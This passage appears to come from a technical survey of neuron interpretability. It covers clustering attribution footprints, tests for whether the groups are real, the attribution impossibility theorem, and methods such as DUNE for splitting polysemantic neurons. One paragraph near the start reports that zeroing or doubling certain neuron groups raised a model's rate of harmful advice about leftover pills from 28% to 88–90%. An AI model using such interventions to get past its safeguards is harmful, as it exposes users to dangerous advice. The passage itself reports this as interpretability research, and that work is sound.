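The model outputs the state instead of its capital when the "capital" group is removed. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group often seems to make the model lose the information about which state it is. Earlier work found the same structure but required people to sort the neurons by hand.

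Results on two further questions in the appendix were more mixed. Removing the "capital" group had the expected effect on both, raising "California" to 87.1% and "Georgia" to 96.5%. Removing the groups for particular places had less consistent effects. Removing "Los Angeles California" left "Sacramento" at 89.1%, only slightly below its value after most other removals. On the Georgia question, the model gave the state's name more often than "Atlanta" even after removals that had almost no effect, so there was no reliable correct answer to disrupt.

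*ADAG* also applied the method to a prompt that sometimes gets the model to give harmful advice about leftover pills. A group of 13 neurons fires on the word "pills", and setting their activations to zero raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 88%. Doubling the activations of another group, which fires on "ridiculous", raised the share to 90%. The token footprints helped here because they pointed to single words in the prompt.

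An analyst can use this setup to study one neuron. Unlike token footprints from unrelated texts, those from a template line up, as long as each slot always has the same number of tokens. In 50 versions of the Dallas question, the city would always be in the same position, so the analyst could cluster the neuron's footprints directly. The groups would describe the neuron's behaviour only on that kind of question.

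### Activation, gradient or both

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) also groups neurons, but over millions of ordinary texts. It compares different scores for picking the important neurons, which provides some evidence on whether multiplying the activation by the gradient helps.

For each text, they scored the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B at the last position by the absolute value of activation times gradient, using the gradient of the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. They kept the top five neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, and used a network algorithm to find tightly linked communities.

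They then tested the communities on new texts by setting neurons to zero. A community explains a text if three conditions hold within the same set of layers:

- removing the community changes the next-token prediction substantially;
- removing nearly all the MLP neurons in those layers also changes it substantially;
- keeping the community while removing nearly all the others leaves the prediction almost unchanged.

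Both kinds of large removal left in place a few neurons that are important on more than a fifth of all texts. Coverage is the share of texts that at least one community explains in at least one layer. That community may not explain the whole prediction, since the other layers continue to work normally.

The main experiment used ten million texts and found coverage of 10.3%. Coverage fell to 8.7% when a single community had to explain at least four layers and to 3.3% when it had to explain twelve. The comparison of scores used one million texts and counted the 10,000 most useful communities for each score.

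| How neurons were scored | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
| Standardized activation | 2.53% |
| Random baseline: communities with shuffled members | 2.91% |

Activation alone did no better than the shuffled communities. How strongly a neuron fires is evidently a poor guide to whether it matters to the prediction. The gradient alone also falls short, because a neuron can matter in principle while hardly firing.

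This supports the product used in Input×Gradient only indirectly. The coverage test measures effects on the next token, and the gradient scores use information about that token while the activation scores don't, so the gradient scores were likely to have some advantage from the start. The study also scored neurons by their effect on the output, whereas a footprint scores them by their effect on another neuron.

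Removing drivers one at a time can mislead, because other drivers can make up for the missing one. In one community, six neurons in six layers make the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing all six drastically changed the prediction, but removing any one had almost no effect. A footprint could correctly rank such a driver highly even if setting that driver alone to zero does nothing.

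Each run of the algorithm places a neuron in only one community, although a polysemantic neuron should belong to several. Shilov and colleagues combine runs at six levels of detail, which allows some overlap, and suggest overlapping communities as a next step.

### PRISM: grouping by text similarity

PRISM, the method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, clusters a neuron's texts by meaning, without using what drives the activations. It forms five groups with k-means, then a language model describes each group from the 20 texts in it that activate the neuron most strongly.

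PRISM ranks 512-token excerpts by a neuron's average activation, so it tends to find excerpts in which the neuron is active over long stretches and can miss its response to a single rare word. For example, an excerpt in which the neuron fires at 10 on one token and is silent on the rest averages about 0.02, so it ranks below an excerpt with a weak activation of 0.1 throughout.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* scores a description by having a language model write ten texts that match it, then comparing the neuron's activations on them with those on 1,000 random texts. The score is the probability that a matching text activates the neuron more strongly than a random one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the score of an earlier method that writes one description per neuron or feature.

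| Units | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | One description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small, sparse autoencoder features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, sparse autoencoder features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The best of the five descriptions scores well for neurons, but picking the best after scoring them would raise the result even if the differences were noise. If a neuron had five meanings, all five descriptions should score well. The average for Llama neurons is close to chance, which suggests that many of those groups don't correspond to anything the neurons detect.

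PRISM also computes a polysemanticity score from the similarity between a neuron's five descriptions. Seven people who labelled the groups for eight neurons and features gave broadly similar ratings. That supports the score as a measure of how varied the texts look to people, but people reading the same texts can't see what drove the neuron either.

### Using both kinds of grouping

Grouping by text similarity and grouping by drivers fail in different cases. A second feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B helps the model produce phrases such as "on the basis of" and "based on". Its example texts include one about star clusters and another about quantum tunnelling, which an embedding of the whole text could easily separate by topic. Drivers are more likely to reveal the phrase they share. Drivers could also separate the anatomical texts from the medical texts with abbreviations, which an embedding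 might merge.

Clustering by text similarity works better when a model recognizes one concept in several ways. A neuron for doctors might fire because of the word "doctor" in one text and because of "stethoscope" and "ward" in another. Driver-based clustering may split these texts into two groups even though they are about the same thing. PRISM is also easier to run because it needs only the activations, not the model's weights or gradients.

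Golimblevskaia and colleagues compare CircuitLens with descriptions written without grouping but don't compare it with PRISM, so it isn't clear how often the two approaches disagree on the same units. An analyst can check whether they disagree on a particular neuron by clustering the same activation instances both ways.

| | Same drivers | Different drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Similar texts | probably one concept | two triggers within one topic, or one concept recognized in two ways |
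| Dissimilar texts | a trigger that occurs across topics, or an earlier unit that is itself polysemantic | probably separate meanings |

The cases where the two groupings disagree are most worth reading closely. For these, it helps to embed only a short passage around the firing token and its main drivers.

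## Testing whether the groups are real

K-means splits every neuron's activations into as many groups as the analyst asks for, so the groups need testing before anyone treats them as concepts. The easiest tests use only the footprints, and can reveal that a grouping is an artifact of the data, the settings or the method. Silencing drivers takes more work, but it measures what makes the neuron fire.

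### Shuffled footprints

The first test compares the groups with those found in data that have no clusters. To make such data, the analyst puts the footprints in a table, with one row per instance and one column per unit, and shuffles each column separately. Each unit keeps the same scores, but the scores no longer occur in their original combinations. The analyst then rescales and clusters the shuffled rows as before.

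A simple measure of separation is the share of the total squared variation that disappears when each footprint is compared with its group's centre instead of the overall average. If 50 dogs have the footprint (4, 1, 0, 0, 0) and 50 grids have (0, 0, 4, 1, 0), two groups explain 100% of the variation in the real table and about 47% in a shuffled one. So 47% would be no evidence of two meanings here, even though it may look high. With 199 shuffles, the real groups pass at the 5% level if at most nine shuffles separate at least as well as they do. If more do, the analyst should treat the neuron as having one group.

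Shuffling also destroys correlations within a single concept, so a neuron with only one meaning can pass the test. Suppose a neuron detects only dogs, and its fur and snout scores both grow with the size of the dog. If the two scores follow bell curves with equal spread and a correlation of 0.9, two groups explain about 60% of the variation in the real footprints but only 32% after shuffling.

A second comparison fixes this by using a single bell-shaped cloud with the same correlations as the real footprints. To draw a point from it, the analyst multiplies each footprint's deviation from the average by a separate random number from a standard normal distribution, sums the results, divides by the square root of the number of footprints and adds the average back. For the dog neuron, two groups explain 60% of this cloud, the same as for the real footprints, so the neuron now fails. For the dogs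 and grids, they explain about 64% of the cloud, well below the 100% for the real footprints. If a single concept has very skewed scores, two groups could still explain more of its footprints than of the cloud, so real groups should pass both comparisons.

If none of a layer's 2,048 neurons has real groups and each is tested at the 5% level, about 102 should still pass by chance. CUTTIE, the procedure in *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing*, addresses a similar problem in testing which units carry information about a prediction target. It uses one sample to arrange a layer's units in a tree of clusters and another to test the clusters. A cluster with c of the layer's M units passes only if its p-value is at most 0.05 · c/M, which keeps the chance of any false discovery in the layer at about 5%.

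Using separate samples for clustering and testing matters for footprints too. k-means picks the split that best fits its input data, so the two groups will appear different when tested on that same data, even if it is only noise.

### The adjusted Rand index

Several of the remaining tests compare two groupings of the same instances with the adjusted Rand index introduced earlier, which counts pairs. Let N be the number of pairs of instances, P the number that share a group in the first grouping, Q the number that share one in the second, and S the number that share one in both. Then

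ARI = (S − PQ/N) / ((P + Q)/2 − PQ/N)

The term PQ/N is the value of S to expect by chance, given the sizes of the groups.

For example, Input×Gradient divides ten instances into two groups of five, and Integrated Gradients moves one of them across:

| | Integrated Gradients, group 1 | Integrated Gradients, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient, group 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Input×Gradient, group 2 | 1 | 4 |

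Here N = 45, P = 10 + 10 = 20, Q = 15 + 6 = 21 and S = 10 + 6 = 16. Chance agreement is 20 × 21/45 = 9.33, so the index is (16 − 9.33)/(20.5 − 9.33) = 0.60. The two groupings agree on 80% of all pairs, but much of that agreement would happen by chance.

The correction for chance matters most when the groups are very unequal. If two methods each divide 100 instances into groups of 98 and 2, and their small groups share no instances, they agree on 92% of pairs of instances but have an adjusted Rand index of −0.02.

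The index can be high even when a grouping loses a rare concept. In the earlier example with 49 full-view dogs, 49 close-ups and 2 mazes, k-means with three groups puts the mazes in their own group, while k-means with two groups puts them with the full-view dogs. The index between these two groupings is 0.96. Printing the table of counts next to the index helps, because the table shows what happened to the small groups.

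### New data, new seeds and a second method

To test a grouping on new data, the analyst splits the instances into two halves and clusters each half separately. The analyst then groups the second half again by assigning each instance to the nearest centre from the first half. The groups pass if the adjusted Rand index between this grouping and the second half's own clusters is close to 1. A low value means that the groups depend on which examples were in the sample. When a meaning is rare, though, the value may be low only because half the sample contains too few examples of it, and repeating the test with more data would show whether that is the cause.

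An even easier test is to repeat the grouping with different random seeds, so that k-means starts from different centres and GradientSHAP draws different baselines and path points. If the groups change from run to run, they fail this test, and there is no point in comparing them with anything else.

If a group doesn't reappear after the whole network is retrained, it can still be a correct description of the original neuron. *Signal or noise?* compared heatmaps from heart-recording classifiers that differed only in their training seeds. All the classifiers performed well, but their heatmaps had an average correlation of just 0.52. Networks can evidently reach similar accuracy in different ways, and a neuron in one may have no counterpart in another.

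The next test repeats the analysis with a second attribution method. One layer back from the pre-activation, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give mathematically identical footprints, so their agreement is not evidence that the groups are real. Across more layers, the groups pass if the index between methods is about as high as the index between runs of one method. However, gradient methods can agree because they share an error, as they do with the normalization step in transformers.

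A more independent check is to compute the footprint without gradients, by setting each unit to zero in turn and recording how far the activation falls. For 2,048 units and 100 instances, this takes 204,800 partial forward passes, which is feasible for a few neurons.

### Random weights

A grouping may also reflect the pictures rather than the neuron. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested heatmaps for this problem by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't show what the network has learned.

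"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the weights of Inception v3 and two smaller networks layer by layer, starting at the output. The plain gradient changed a great deal, while Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, did not change. With Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird was still recognizable after several blocks of Inception had been randomized, and the absolute values of the scores still resembled the originals. When signs were included, though, the rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

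Adebayo and colleagues got a similar result when they trained networks on shuffled labels. The signs in the heatmaps changed, but the shapes of the digits were still visible. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input's pattern appears in the heatmap whatever the network has learned.

Later work disputed how much the test proves. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation was close to zero once the last layer was random. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites other replies showing that Integrated Gradients passes if the signs are kept, and that the same method can pass on one task and fail on another.

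Binder and colleagues add two objections. First, the test favours noisy methods. Pure noise gets an excellent score because two random heatmaps have nothing in common. Second, randomizing from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact, so an accurate heatmap should stay similar too. In a ResNet-34, skip connections carry values around the random layer, and the class scores before and after randomization were clearly correlated. The team also found that although Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants do badly with random weights, they did better than the gradient methods when the experimenters covered parts of the image and measured the effect.

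Randomizing the layers above a neuron would not change its attributions, because they don't depend on those layers. A useful randomization test gives the neuron random incoming weights and clusters the same instances again. The neuron may no longer fire on those instances, so the analyst has to compute attributions for its pre-activation instead.

The groups for the earlier dog-and-grid neuron can pass or fail this test, depending on the pictures. With the trained weights, the dog under the sky had the same footprint direction as the indoor dog. With random weights of (1, −2, −1, 1, 1), its footprint has a cosine similarity of 0.79 with that of the fence under the sky and 0.49 with that of the indoor dog. The groups change, which shows that they depended on the neuron's trained weights, so they pass. If no picture contained sky, the dogs and grids would share no active units. Almost any weights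 would then separate them, so the groups would probably fail.

Unchanged groups may therefore still be right, but clustering the activations of the layer below would have found them too. Passing the test is also weak evidence, because noise passes. The test is only worth running on groups that survived the change of data and seeds.

### Silencing the drivers

The causal test removes the drivers of group A and checks whether the neuron stops firing for A but not for B.

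1. Set aside some instances of both groups that played no part in the clustering.
2. On the remaining instances, average the footprints within each group. Choose as A's drivers the few units whose average score is much higher in A than in B.
3. On the reserved instances, replace the values of these units with zero or with their average over the dataset, all at once, and run the network from that layer up to the neuron.
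4. Record how far the activation changes on A's instances and on B's.
5. Repeat with B's drivers.
6. Repeat with the same number of randomly chosen units that are about as active, to see how much any removal disturbs the neuron.

The invented neuron for dogs and grids passes cleanly in both directions. Results from a real network will be less tidy.

| Activation on A | Activation on B | Likely explanation |
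|---|---|---|
| falls | holds | the groups have separate drivers: a pass |
| falls | falls | shared drivers, or general damage to the layer |
| holds | holds | other units compensate, or the scores are wrong |
| holds | falls | the scores are wrong for A |

Silencing the drivers together is important because one can make up for another, as in the six-neuron community that Shilov and colleagues found.

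For units one layer back, however, the test is nearly circular, because the scores already show exactly how much removing each unit changes the pre-activation. If the analyst used footprints to decide which held-out examples belong to A, silencing A's drivers will almost certainly affect A more than B.

The test is informative only if its result could have been different. The analyst can sort the reserved instances by class label or by eye instead of by footprint, or silence units several layers down, where the scores are only estimates. The strongest test changes the input, for example by covering the dog in a picture of a dog and a fence, or by showing the neuron new pictures of mazes.

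### How the working assumption fails

All these tests rely on the assumption that different concepts activate the neuron through different drivers and that each concept always does so through the same ones. This can fail in several ways, and a grouping can pass most of the tests even when the assumption is false.

**Different features can drive a neuron's response to the same concept.** A neuron that responds to dogs may be driven by fur when the whole dog is in view and by the snout in a close-up. The two kinds of image then form stable groups with separate drivers, so the causal test can't distinguish them from two concepts. Such cases may be common. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on two language models and looked for four known properties of sentences, such as tense and sentiment. Most features responded to only one property,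 but each property was spread over many features, and a simple classifier usually needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy.

A concept might use ten units, with each picture of it activating a random five that contribute equally. Two pictures of that concept would then have an average cosine of 0.5, the threshold below which Hesse and colleagues suspected two meanings.

Intermediate examples help test whether two groups are distinct. If pictures of dogs at middle distance have footprints that fall between the two groups, the groups are probably ends of one range. Unrelated concepts, such as dogs and mazes, have no natural halfway point.

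**Two concepts can merge before they reach the neuron.** If one unit in the layer below fires for both dogs and mazes and drives the neuron for both, their footprints are identical, and no test on that layer can separate the two concepts. A tight group of footprints whose pictures look unrelated is a warning sign. Recomputing the footprints over a lower layer may separate the pictures, or it may confirm that they share something, as neuron 271's windmills and dogs' ears seem to.

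**The sample leaves out a weak concept.** If dogs activate a neuron at about 10 and mazes at no more than 6, the 100 strongest instances will probably all be dogs. Foote's cut-off of 75% of the maximum would miss the mazes as well. More data makes this worse, because the extra dogs push the mazes further down the ranking.

Ranking by size can be unreliable, as a simulation of a related task in *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* shows. The task was to pick out the informative units among 32. Selecting the units with the largest average scores included a wrong one in almost every run and found only about half of the right ones, whether the sample had 200 sequences or 4,000. Sampling activation instances from the whole range of strengths, for example 20 from each fifth of the range, makes a weak concept easier to find.

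**A unit corrects for the background.** *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews evidence that Integrated Gradients, SHAP and many other methods give scores to "suppressor" variables, which have no statistical connection with the target but which a model uses to cancel noise in other variables. Because of suppressors, a reader can misinterpret even an exact footprint.

A fur unit and a grid unit may both also respond to brightness, while a third unit responds only to brightness. A neuron that adds the first two and subtracts twice the third then detects fur or grids regardless of brightness.

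| Picture | Brightness | Activation | Footprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright dog | 3 | 1 | (4, 3, −6) |
| Bright maze | 3 | 1 | (3, 4, −6) |
| Dark dog | 0 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |

The bright dog's scores have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the bright maze's and 0.51 with the dark dog's. Clustering would therefore group these pictures by brightness, although brightness has no effect on the neuron's activation. The causal test shows that this grouping is wrong, because silencing fur and grid, the units with the largest positive scores for the bright pictures, also stops the neuron from firing on the dark dog.

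### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves the theorem mentioned earlier, that methods that are both complete and linear may do no better than guessing. Linear here means that whenever the output is a sum of functions of one input each, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

The theorem is about using a score to infer how the output responds to changes in one input near its current value. It has two conditions:

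- The input can take any value in a range around its current one, and some of the baselines lie in that range but outside the neighbourhood in question.
- The model could be any member of a class rich enough to combine the chosen local behaviour with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Someone who sees only the scores and has to decide between any two local behaviours, such as rising and falling, has a true-positive rate and a true-negative rate. The theorem states that the guaranteed values of these two rates add up to at most 1, the same total as guessing.

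A complete score depends on the output at the baseline, which can be far from the input. With one input at 1 and a baseline of 0, the score is a(1) − a(0), where a is the neuron's activation. A neuron whose activation rises steadily from 0 to 1 gets a score of 1. A neuron whose activation rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1 gets the same score, even though a small increase in the input would now lower its activation. Two neurons can also behave identically near the input and get different scores because they differ at the baseline.

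This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the scores are usually wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images, where each input was a single pixel.

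Of the three footprint methods, the theorem covers Integrated Gradients directly. It also covers the expected value of GradientSHAP without noise, because Bilodeau and colleagues define Integrated Gradients over a distribution of baselines. It doesn't apply to Input×Gradient, because that method is not complete. For a non-zero input, dividing the Input×Gradient score by the input gives the local slope, but the score can still be badly wrong about larger changes, such as removing the input.

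The theorem limits footprints less than its name suggests. One layer back, the pre-activation is a known weighted sum, so the theorem's second condition fails and every method gives the right answer. Further back, we usually want to know what happens when a driver is removed, meaning reset to the baseline. With a single baseline, the theorem covers only neighbourhoods that exclude the baseline value, so it doesn't apply to removal. If the inputs' effects are additive, a complete and linear score for an input equals the fall in activation when that input is reset.

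But this isn't true when inputs interact. In the earlier min(1, 3) example, removing the input that scored 0 would silence the neuron.

Sorting instances also differs from the task in the theorem, because an analyst compares many footprints from one fixed network and doesn't have to infer local behaviour from any of them. The underlying problem can still affect the groups. Suppose a neuron's activation rises with slope 2 until its input reaches 2, then falls with slope −2. Inputs of 1 and 3 both give an activation of 2 and an Integrated Gradients score of 2, so they look alike, but a slightly larger input would raise the activation in the first case and lower it in the second. Input×Gradient separates them, with scores of 2 and −6.

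Grouping the two is reasonable if the question is what produced the activation, but misleading if someone then claims that more of the input would excite the neuron. The theorem is therefore a stronger reason for caution in interpreting the groups than in forming them.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly. They prove that this works for detecting whether an output is sensitive to an input, provided the model's steepness is limited. In their example with ten inputs, roughly 20,000 runs are enough to detect a sensitive model more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

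Silencing drivers applies the same idea to a few chosen sets of units rather than every combination. Testing two sets of drivers and 20 random sets for comparison on 100 reserved instances takes 2,200 partial forward passes, plus 100 to record the original activations.

### The limits of automated judges

After these tests, someone still has to decide whether a group shows one concept. Image embeddings such as CLIP and language models that rate or describe examples make this faster, but they measure similarity that people would notice in the pictures or texts. Dreyer and colleagues ask whether the goal is to separate examples that look different or examples that the network treats differently. Without access to the network, these methods can only help separate examples that look different.

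A clear, nameable pattern is also weak evidence. In the simulation with 32 units, some units detected patterns that the network used but that carried no information about the target. Their attribution maps were as clean as those of the informative units, so a judge who saw only the maps could not have told the two kinds of unit apart. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* calls the maps "descriptive" and claims error control only for its selection of units. The same caution applies to the pictures or texts an analyst uses to name a group.

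One safeguard is to mix real groups with random subsets of the same neuron's examples and have the judge rate them all without being told which are real. If the random subsets get equally confident descriptions, the judge's approval is weak evidence that the groups are real. The ratings should also be based on examples that weren't used to write the descriptions.

An accurate description of what makes a neuron fire doesn't establish what the neuron does for the model. Mueller and colleagues tested whether features that detect a concept also control it. For each property of a sentence, they found the autoencoder feature that tracked it best, forced that feature to a high value and measured the effect on all the properties. The target property usually changed in the intended direction, but many others changed too. The average ratio of the effect on the target to the combined effect on the other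 properties ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models and types of autoencoder, so the combined side effects were typically larger than the intended effect in every setting.

The features hardly interacted, either. Forcing two at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, yet each still affected several properties. Mueller and colleagues conclude that a lack of interaction between two sets of components is not enough to show that they do independent jobs. Their sentences came from an artificial grammar with only four properties, so the side effects may be larger or smaller in ordinary text. But the conclusion also applies to footprints with no drivers in common. Such footprints show that the neuron fired for different reasons, but not whether the two cases affect the rest of the model differently. To find out, an analyst has to change the neuron's activation on one group at a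 time and measure the model's output. DUNE's steering results, discussed in the next section, are relevant to this test.

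## Splitting a neuron along its groups

A neuron's activation is difficult to change for one group at a time because a single value covers all its groups. Hesse et al. and Bağcı et al. rebuild the layer, replacing the neuron with several units, one for each group, whose values combine to give the neuron's original value. The network's output stays the same, but an analyst can inspect or edit each concept separately.

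### Labels or separate units

PURE, the k-means method, only labels a neuron's activations by group. The resulting "virtual neurons" are not part of the network, so an analyst can't set one to zero or search for the image that activates it most, as they could with a real unit.

Separate units also handle mixed cases. If a dog stands behind a wire fence, they give a value for each concept, while a label can name only one.

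The split separates the neuron's activations by cause, but it doesn't change how the neuron affects the rest of the network. Later layers still receive only the combined value, so an activation of 5 affects them the same way whether it came from a dog or a grid.

### Splitting by class

Hesse and colleagues split channels in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, using ImageNet's class labels.

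1. Find candidates. A channel is relevant to a class if it receives more than 3% of the attribution for the class score in over 75% of the class's training images. A channel that is relevant to two or more classes is a candidate.
2. Average the channel's Input×Gradient footprints over each class. If the two averages have a cosine similarity below 0.5, treat the channel as polysemantic.
3. Make two copies of the channel, one per class. From each copy, remove the connections to units that mainly serve the other class.
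4. Add a residual channel that keeps only the connections present in both copies, and subtract its value from the sum of the copies.

Hesse and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.5 by hand, after comparing the cosines with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Almost all pairs of classes with a cosine below 0.5 were far apart in WordNet.

In step 3, a unit loses its connection to the first copy if its average score for the first class is less than ρ times its average score for the second. ρ is between 0 and 1, and a lower value removes fewer of the units that excite the channel. The method picks the ρ that makes each copy respond most selectively to its own class on the training images.

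Suppose a neuron has weights (2, 1, 2, 1, 2) on units for fur, snouts, grid lines, outlines and wheels. It fires for dogs, with values (2, 1, 0, 1, 0) below it, and for grids, with values (0, 0, 2, 1, 0). With ρ = 0.5, the split looks like this:

| | Fur | Snouts | Grid lines | Outlines | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average footprint, dogs | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
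| Average footprint, grids | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog channel | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grid channel | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Residual channel (subtracted) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In every column, the dog weight plus the grid weight minus the residual weight equals the original weight. On a dog, the three channels have the values 6, 1 and 1, and 6 + 1 − 1 gives the original sum of 6.

A large residual can also be a sign that the neuron has a third meaning. For example, a car with a wheel value of 3 gives all three channels a value of 6, and neither copy is specific to cars.

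### How well the class split works

Channel 1660 was relevant to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its average footprints for the two had a cosine of 0.47. After the split, one new channel closely followed the original on new pictures of clocks and barely responded to cauliflowers, while the other did the reverse. Feature visualization showed a mixture of both objects for the original channel and mostly one object for each new channel. Faint cauliflower patterns remained in the clock channel's image, which Hesse and colleagues think may come from connections that both channels keep.

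Across all the polysemantic channels in the paper, the two new channels averaged 114% and 125% of the original activation on their intended concepts, and −9% and −21% on the other concept. The paper's text and table differ on which channel has which negative value, but both values are small.

The removal rule probably explains why some values are negative and others exceed 100%. Suppose a unit lowers the channel's value on cauliflowers and is inactive on clocks. Its average score is below zero for cauliflowers and zero for clocks, so the rule keeps its connection in the clock channel and removes it from the cauliflower channel. On cauliflowers, the clock channel's value then falls below zero, while the cauliflower channel's value rises above the original. So each new channel can keep units that suppress the other concept.

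The residual averaged close to zero, so Hesse and colleagues conclude that it needs no separate explanation. But they measured it only on pictures from the two classes, which can't rule out a third meaning, as the car example shows.

The method needs class labels, so it can miss a concept that doesn't correspond to a class, such as a watermark. It also separates only two concepts at a time, although Hesse and colleagues expect that applying it repeatedly would separate more.

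### How DUNE divides the weights

DUNE needs no labels and can split a neuron into any number of subunits. Bağcı and colleagues called it ELUDe in an earlier version of their paper.

1. Collect the neuron's strongest activation instances, 400,000 in the main experiment.
2. Compute each instance's exact one-layer footprint and scale it to length 1.
3. Cluster the footprints with HDBSCAN. If it finds only one group, leave the neuron as it is.
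4. Average the footprints in each group, giving more weight to instances that clearly belong, and scale the average to length 1.
5. Divide each of the neuron's weights among the subunits according to these averages, so that the shares add up to the original weight.
6. Add the subunits' values to recover the neuron.

A margin, again called ρ, controls how exclusive the division in step 5 is. For each neuron, DUNE tries 20 values from 0.05 to 1 and keeps the one for which each subunit fires most strongly, compared with the other subunits, on its own group's instances.

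A simple rule of this kind is enough to show the arithmetic. Each subunit gets an equal share of a weight if its group's average score for that unit is at least ρ times the highest group's. With ρ = 0.5, the earlier neuron divides as follows:

| | Fur | Snouts | Grid lines | Outlines | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average footprint, dogs (length 1) | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Average footprint, grids (length 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0 |
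| Dog subunit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Grid subunit | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

| Picture | Dog subunit | Grid subunit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Grid | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Car | 3 | 3 | 6 |

With ρ = 1, the whole outline weight would go to the grid subunit, because 0.243 is slightly more than 0.236. Assigning each weight entirely to one subunit seems to lower coherence in practice. When Bağcı and colleagues used the same ρ for every neuron, their coherence score (defined below) stayed between 61.9 and 64.5 for ρ up to 0.95 and dropped to 50.1 at ρ = 1.

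DUNE has no residual, so nothing flags the car as a third concept. This matters for rare concepts, because a concept with fewer than 1,000 instances (the default minimum group size) gets no subunit of its own. The subunits still have to add up to the neuron, so the rare concept's activation ends up in subunits for other concepts.

The number of subunits also depends on the settings. Bağcı and colleagues adjusted the sample size and the minimum group size until DUNE had about as many units as the methods it was compared with, which gave an average of eight subunits per neuron in the main experiment. This average is therefore not an estimate of how many meanings a neuron has.

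Nor does the exact sum show that the groups are right. A random division of the weights also adds up to the original neuron.

### Results on DINOv2

Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE on the last layer of the image transformer DINOv2. Its main rivals were sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a new set of features for the whole layer. They used five measures:

- **Coherence (C-Score)** is the average cosine similarity between the 100 pictures that activate a unit most, with more weight on stronger activations. It compares DINOv2's own representations of the pictures at the positions where the unit fires.
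- **Predictability (SIM@1)** is the correlation between a unit's activation on new pictures and a prediction based on a single named concept.
- **Win rate** is how often three vision-language models, taken by majority, found a unit's nine strongest pictures more coherent than those of a unit from another method.
- **Accuracy** is the share of ImageNet pictures classified correctly when the method's version of the activations replaces the original.
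- **R²** is the share of the variation in the original activations that the method reproduces.

| Method | Coherence | Predictability | Win rate | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 36.2 | 10.5 | 43% | 84.3% | 100% |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | 56.9 | 31.8 | 57% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Archetypal SAE | 51.6 | 33.0 | 56% | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 22.6 | 8.1 | 27% | 84.3% | 99.97% |
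| Semi-NMF | 51.2 | 25.7 | 78% | 78.3% | 57.2% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 67% | 84.3% | 100% |

DUNE clearly improves on the original neurons. Its lead over the best SAEs is less certain, because it is large for coherence but only about one point for predictability. The judges preferred Semi-NMF, a matrix factorization that loses over 40% of the variation. When similarity was measured with CLIP instead of DINOv2, DUNE's lead over Matching Pursuit fell from 8 points to 2.5.

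An ablation shows why coherence alone is a poor guide. Bağcı and colleagues built units in five ways and had the judges rank them.

| How the units are built | Coherence | Predictability | Judges' rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random division of the weights | 35.7 | 13.4 | 4 |
| Clusters of the layer's activations, HDBSCAN | 80.1 | 25.7 | 3 |
| Clusters of the layer's activations, k-means | 78.6 | 27.3 | 5 |
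| Footprints, k-means | 52.7 | 35.6 | 2 |
| Footprints, HDBSCAN (DUNE) | 64.9 | 34.1 | 1 |

Clustering the layer's activations gives by far the highest coherence, but the score compares pictures in the same space where those clusters were formed. The k-means version comes second on coherence and last with the judges. The random division does little better than the original neurons, so DUNE's gains come from the footprints, not just from having more units.

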